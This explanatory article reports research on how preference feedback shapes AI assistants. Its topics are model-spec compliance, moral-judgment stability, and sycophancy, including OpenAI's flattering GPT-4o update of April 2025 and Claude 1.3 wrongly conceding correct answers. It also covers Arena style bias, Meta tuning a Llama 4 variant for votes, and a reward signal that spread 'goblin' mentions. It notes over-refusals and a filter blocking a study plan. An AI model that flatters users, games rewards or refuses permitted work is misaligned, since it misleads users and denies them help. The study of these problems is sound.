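The five OpenAI models are the most informative, because they share one public set of guidelines, the Model Spec. Three language models judged whether their answers complied, and the majority decided:

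| Requests | All five answers comply | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five different answers all break the guidelines, there may be no answer that follows them. Zhang and colleagues found cases where this seems true. Under the guidelines, the assistant should assume good intentions and also avoid assisting harm. When a request could serve either research or misuse, and the guidelines don't list the risk, the assistant breaks one of these principles whether it helps or refuses.

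Models can also agree with each other and still break the guidelines. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Under the guidelines, the assistant should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and in one example it helps a tobacco company with a business plan. But the assistant should also be factually accurate, so it isn't clear that writing the essay would have complied either.

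In other cases the guidelines were not specific enough. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed every answer because nothing in the guidelines marked the more helpful refusals as better.

The judges often interpreted the rules differently. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, a rate similar to that of human raters comparing chat answers. One dispute was about a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. One judge found no false statement in it, while another considered the omission itself inaccurate.

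Having too few comparisons probably contributes to these differences, since 3,307 values form about 5.5 million pairs, more than the number of comparisons in any published set from hired raters. But more labels wouldn't resolve a contradiction in the instructions, because labels from raters who followed one principle would cancel out labels from raters who followed the other. Some differences didn't come from comparisons. For example, a separate safety filter on Claude 4 Opus blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology.

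Many of the differences also correlated with the developer. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often, while OpenAI models expressed efficiency more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretraining data, alignment data and guidelines could all be causes. Values such as business effectiveness showed no clear pattern by developer, although some models expressed them 4.5 times as often as others. The team suspects that developers pay less attention to these values in training. If so, more comparisons would be most likely to help with these values.

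### Assistants' values under rewording

A developer's guidelines and training data don't change when a user rephrases a question, so a stable assistant should give the same verdict. The largest of the 2026 tests discussed here is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, which collected 129,156 judgements of moral dilemmas from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers changed how each dilemma was told without changing the underlying conflict.

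Surface changes altered the verdict only 7.5% of the time. Assistants' wording is partly random, so the researchers also asked the same question three times. The models gave inconsistent verdicts in 4% to 13% of these repeats. Most of the apparent effect of rewording was therefore due to randomness.

Telling the same dilemma from a different point of view changed the verdict 24.3% of the time, well above that level. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under surface changes but changed when the point of view did. This could be a weakness, because the advice users get depends on how they tell the story. It could also be partly reasonable, since the choice of narrator can suggest unstated facts.

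Unstable verdicts were most common in ambiguous dilemmas. More comparisons might not help there, because raters would probably disagree too.

Newer models have shown similar stability. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical decisions that involve competing values. The researchers reworded the phrases that expressed a value, changing between a fifth and all of the words. On average, fewer than 9% of decisions changed at any level of rewording, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when they repeated the original question. They also reversed the values, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment, to see how the models responded to a real change in meaning.

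*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 questions, such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first, and also found no statistically reliable effect of paraphrasing. The researchers caution that other kinds of rewording might still have an effect.

A model's overall score can shift even when its answers to single questions are stable, because small changes in the same direction on many questions can add up. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), answers to the official wording of 62 political questions correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with answers to a paraphrase. Yet GPT-3.5's economic scores in two languages differed by 2.1 points with the official wording but hardly at all with the paraphrase.

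Other tests found that models were more sensitive to how questions are asked. According to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), Rupprecht and colleagues found that larger models were generally more stable on World Values Survey questions, but that paraphrasing and option order still affected every model. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that a model can pass such tests and still change its moral stance when a question is phrased negatively. The format can matter too, but *GYROval* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether forcing a model to choose between fixed options makes its values look stronger or weaker.

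### Separating the causes

Each possible cause of inconsistency calls for a different control:

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Scarce comparisons | Change the number of different comparisons, but keep the base model, method and number of training steps the same |
| Pretraining | Train different base models on the same comparisons, and test each base before training |
| Ambiguous guidelines | Clarify the guidelines, have raters judge the same pairs again, and retrain |
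| Training method | Train the same base model on the same comparisons with a different method |
| Sampling randomness | Repeat each question without changing it |

Sampling randomness affects assistants but not the reward models discussed here, which always give the same text the same score. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to choose suitable emoji for short texts, five times each, with settings that allowed little randomness. More than half of the texts received inconsistent answers, although both models were highly consistent in mathematics. Choosing emoji is more a matter of taste than of values, but a test of values that tries each wording only once could mistake similar variation for an effect of wording.

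Testing the base model shows whether an inconsistency existed before the assistant's training. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-32B. The values the base model expressed already changed with the perspective it was given, with negative framing and with pressure. The assistant version kept this general tendency, though the size and direction of several effects changed. A shortage of human comparisons couldn't have created the tendency, but it might explain why later training didn't remove it.

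Changes in method can improve consistency without any new human comparisons. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on its own moral arguments, with the model itself assigning the rewards. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. Putting four well-chosen examples in the original model's prompt, without this training, lowered the rate to 2.1%. Unstable verdicts therefore don't always mean that a model has seen too few comparisons.

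The same experiment shows why developers shouldn't train for consistency alone. The researchers also presented disputes from each side in turn and checked whether the model agreed with the narrator. It did so 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% afterwards. The four chosen examples lowered this to 26.8%, while random examples made the verdicts more stable but did not make the model less likely to side with the narrator.

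A stronger experiment would combine the controls by testing two base models, two versions of the guidelines, two training methods and three numbers of comparisons. That makes 24 combinations, or 72 training runs with three runs of each. If having too few comparisons were the main cause of inconsistency, larger sets would improve consistency for nearly every combination of model, guidelines and method. If the guidelines were the cause, clarifying them would help even with the smallest set. Christian and colleagues came closest to this design by varying the base model and the number of comparisons together, but their own training runs used a single method and small models.

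## Cases in deployed assistants where feedback changed behaviour

Outsiders can't run controlled experiments like these on ChatGPT or Claude, because they have neither the training data nor the intermediate versions. They depend on developers' own accounts of behaviour that had to be corrected, and on public sites where people vote on chatbots' answers. Developers mostly explain a change after users have complained, so their accounts can't show how often feedback goes wrong. Developers also rarely say how many ratings or comparisons they used in training.

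### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

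OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, which measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down.

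Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

An assistant can become more flattering without anyone deciding to reward flattery. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 3 points lower on predicted thumbs ratings. If the thumbs ratings get 20% of the weight in the total reward, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 30%, it trails by 0.2. If the KL penalty has β = 0.1 and both answers were equally likely before training, this change in weight takes the best policy from favouring the frank answer by about 7 to 1 to favouring the flattering one by the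 same odds.

The real weights aren't public. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from training runs that left out one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Tests before the release did not stop the sycophantic update. The offline tests, in which OpenAI runs a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was a weak check for sycophancy because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by users' choices between answers. If users reward flattery when they supply training data, they will probably reward it in the trial too.

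Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a release.

OpenAI did not say how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it used, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one user in a thousand gave one rating a week, that would have been 500,000 ratings a week. A percentage estimated from that many ratings has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If users gave flattering answers a thumbs up even 1 percentage point more often than frank ones, the difference would be clear in the data, and a reward model could learn it. More ratings would only have made the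 estimate of this preference more precise. The ratings could help move the assistant a long way towards flattery within one update, though OpenAI had not asked for this and its own guidelines discouraged it.

### How comparisons come to reward agreement

Anthropic researchers had described a likely mechanism two years earlier in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since replaced. When the user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

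To see whether human comparisons encouraged this, the team analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's released data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice when the others were equal. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it hadn't seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the features captured much of what a reward model could learn.

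No single feature moved an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Optimisation can magnify even a 6-point advantage, as it can any other score gap. If training reached its optimum with β = 0.1, it would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by 11.

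Sharma and colleagues found that optimising for the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI comparisons, had mixed effects on sycophancy. As reinforcement learning went on, the policy gave more praise to arguments that the user claimed to like, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated such mistakes less often and were less influenced by users' stated opinions. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and demonstrations probably contributed.

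The same reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers when the team began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The model could evidently detect sycophancy to some extent, but didn't always penalise it.

In another experiment relevant to whether more comparisons would help, the researchers wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared the reward model's scores for sycophantic and truthful answers. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

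A developer could improve the reward model by collecting more comparisons if people reliably chose the truth in such pairs. Online workers tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had no internet access, and the sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because each was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. More comparisons should therefore reduce sycophancy on subjects that raters can judge, but on other subjects they would partly teach the model what convinces raters.

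### Newer evidence on sycophancy

Later work suggests that human comparisons are only part of the explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers from three sets of human comparisons by how far they agreed with the user. A language model did the grading and matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items. The last column below leaves out the pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable:

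| Source of comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's released data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 59% figure for Anthropic's data is close to what one would expect from the 6 points Sharma and colleagues found, although the newer study did not control for other features.

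An assistant should agree with a user who is right, and raters in Anthropic's data and on Chatbot Arena favoured agreement with valid factual claims by a margin of about 14 percentage points. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to favour agreement in general. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and slightly negative in Community Alignment, where raters leaned towards the answer that agreed less.

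Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest the difference comes partly from who the raters were and what they were asked to do. Arena visitors pick whatever they like, while Community Alignment's raters may have paid more attention to the values in the answers. Meta collected that data set and employs the researchers, so an independent check would be useful.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. The team trained a small Llama model using an AI judge whose marking criteria were based on 20 values picked as likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised these values than when they played them down. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. Ibrahim and colleagues, whom the paper cites,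 similarly found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

The largest effect came from information about the user, without further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long text unrelated to any person lowered it slightly. This fits OpenAI's remark that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. A developer could therefore improve its comparisons and still see more sycophancy after adding a memory feature.

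### Length, formatting and tone

People also reward length and formatting, which are much easier to measure than flattery. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, added differences in both to the Bradley–Terry model used to rank chatbots. This separates, as far as possible, the effect of a model's style on votes from the effect of its general quality.

Length mattered most in the LMSYS analysis, with a coefficient of 0.249. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold type were between 0.019 and 0.031. If LMSYS scaled the features in the usual way, by their standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an equally good one about 56% of the time. When the analysis ignored length, the coefficient for lists was higher, at 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

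Adjusting for style changed the ranking. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But LMSYS warns that longer answers may win because they contain better reasoning, in which case the adjustment also removes some credit for quality.

Tone also has an effect. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, repeated the analysis in April 2025, using a language model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, without adjusting for other differences. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. The number of emojis made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for tone, length and formatting.

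*From Lists to Emojis* reports that a reward model developed a significant format bias when biased data made up less than 1% of its training data. The average rater supplied a similar share of Anthropic's released data. One person who strongly liked bulleted lists might therefore slightly affect how the assistant formats its answers, though a real rater's preference would be less consistent than bias that researchers plant on purpose.

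### Tuning a model for Arena votes

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score of 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). That was slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But the score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation, not from the model people could download.

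After complaints, LMArena released more than 2,000 contests involving Meta's Llama 4 variant for public inspection and changed its policies. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The variant dropped from second to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*), so style had contributed to its success. It isn't clear how Meta tuned the variant or how many comparisons that took.

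Developers can also adapt to votes by choosing among finished models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena in a single month before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, the top scorer would, on average, have scored about two standard errors above its true level by luck. If they differed, Meta could see which one voters liked best. The choice of one model from 27 carries less than 5 bits of information, but it can change every answer that users see.

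The same researchers tested how much a developer could gain from the site's data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, with different shares of the training examples taken from Arena contests. The training used about 166,000 examples in all, counting any repeats, so the shares of 30% and 70% correspond to roughly 50,000 and 116,000:

| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-style prompts | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
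|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The first 50,000 Arena examples added 19 percentage points to the win rate, and the next 66,000 or so added only 7. General knowledge did not improve and may have slightly declined. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena. Some of the gains may have come from familiar questions, since 7.3% of the site's December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January 2025.

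The experiment is weaker evidence about comparisons because the models learned by imitating examples instead of from votes, and GPT-4o decided which answers won. The researchers acknowledge that most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Still, the result shows how an assistant can become much better at pleasing one audience without becoming more capable elsewhere.

### A habit traced to one reward signal

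OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most precise public account of a reward changing an assistant's behaviour. It describes how the company found the cause of an odd habit in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in answers from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in others. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the data sets it checked, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned them.

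OpenAI had applied that reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy character. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common in that character's answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the character. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers in later training helped the habit spread. A high-scoring answer that mentioned a goblin could become a demonstration, which made the model still more likely to mention goblins. The demonstrations for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins, along with too many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

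The account gives neither the source of the Nerdy reward (people, a model or a fixed rule) nor the number of judgements it was based on, so it can't be read as a case of too few human comparisons. But it shows that a reward meant for one narrow setting can also change the assistant's behaviour in other settings.

To correct the habit of mentioning goblins, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added a written instruction to Codex, its programming assistant, to suppress these mentions.
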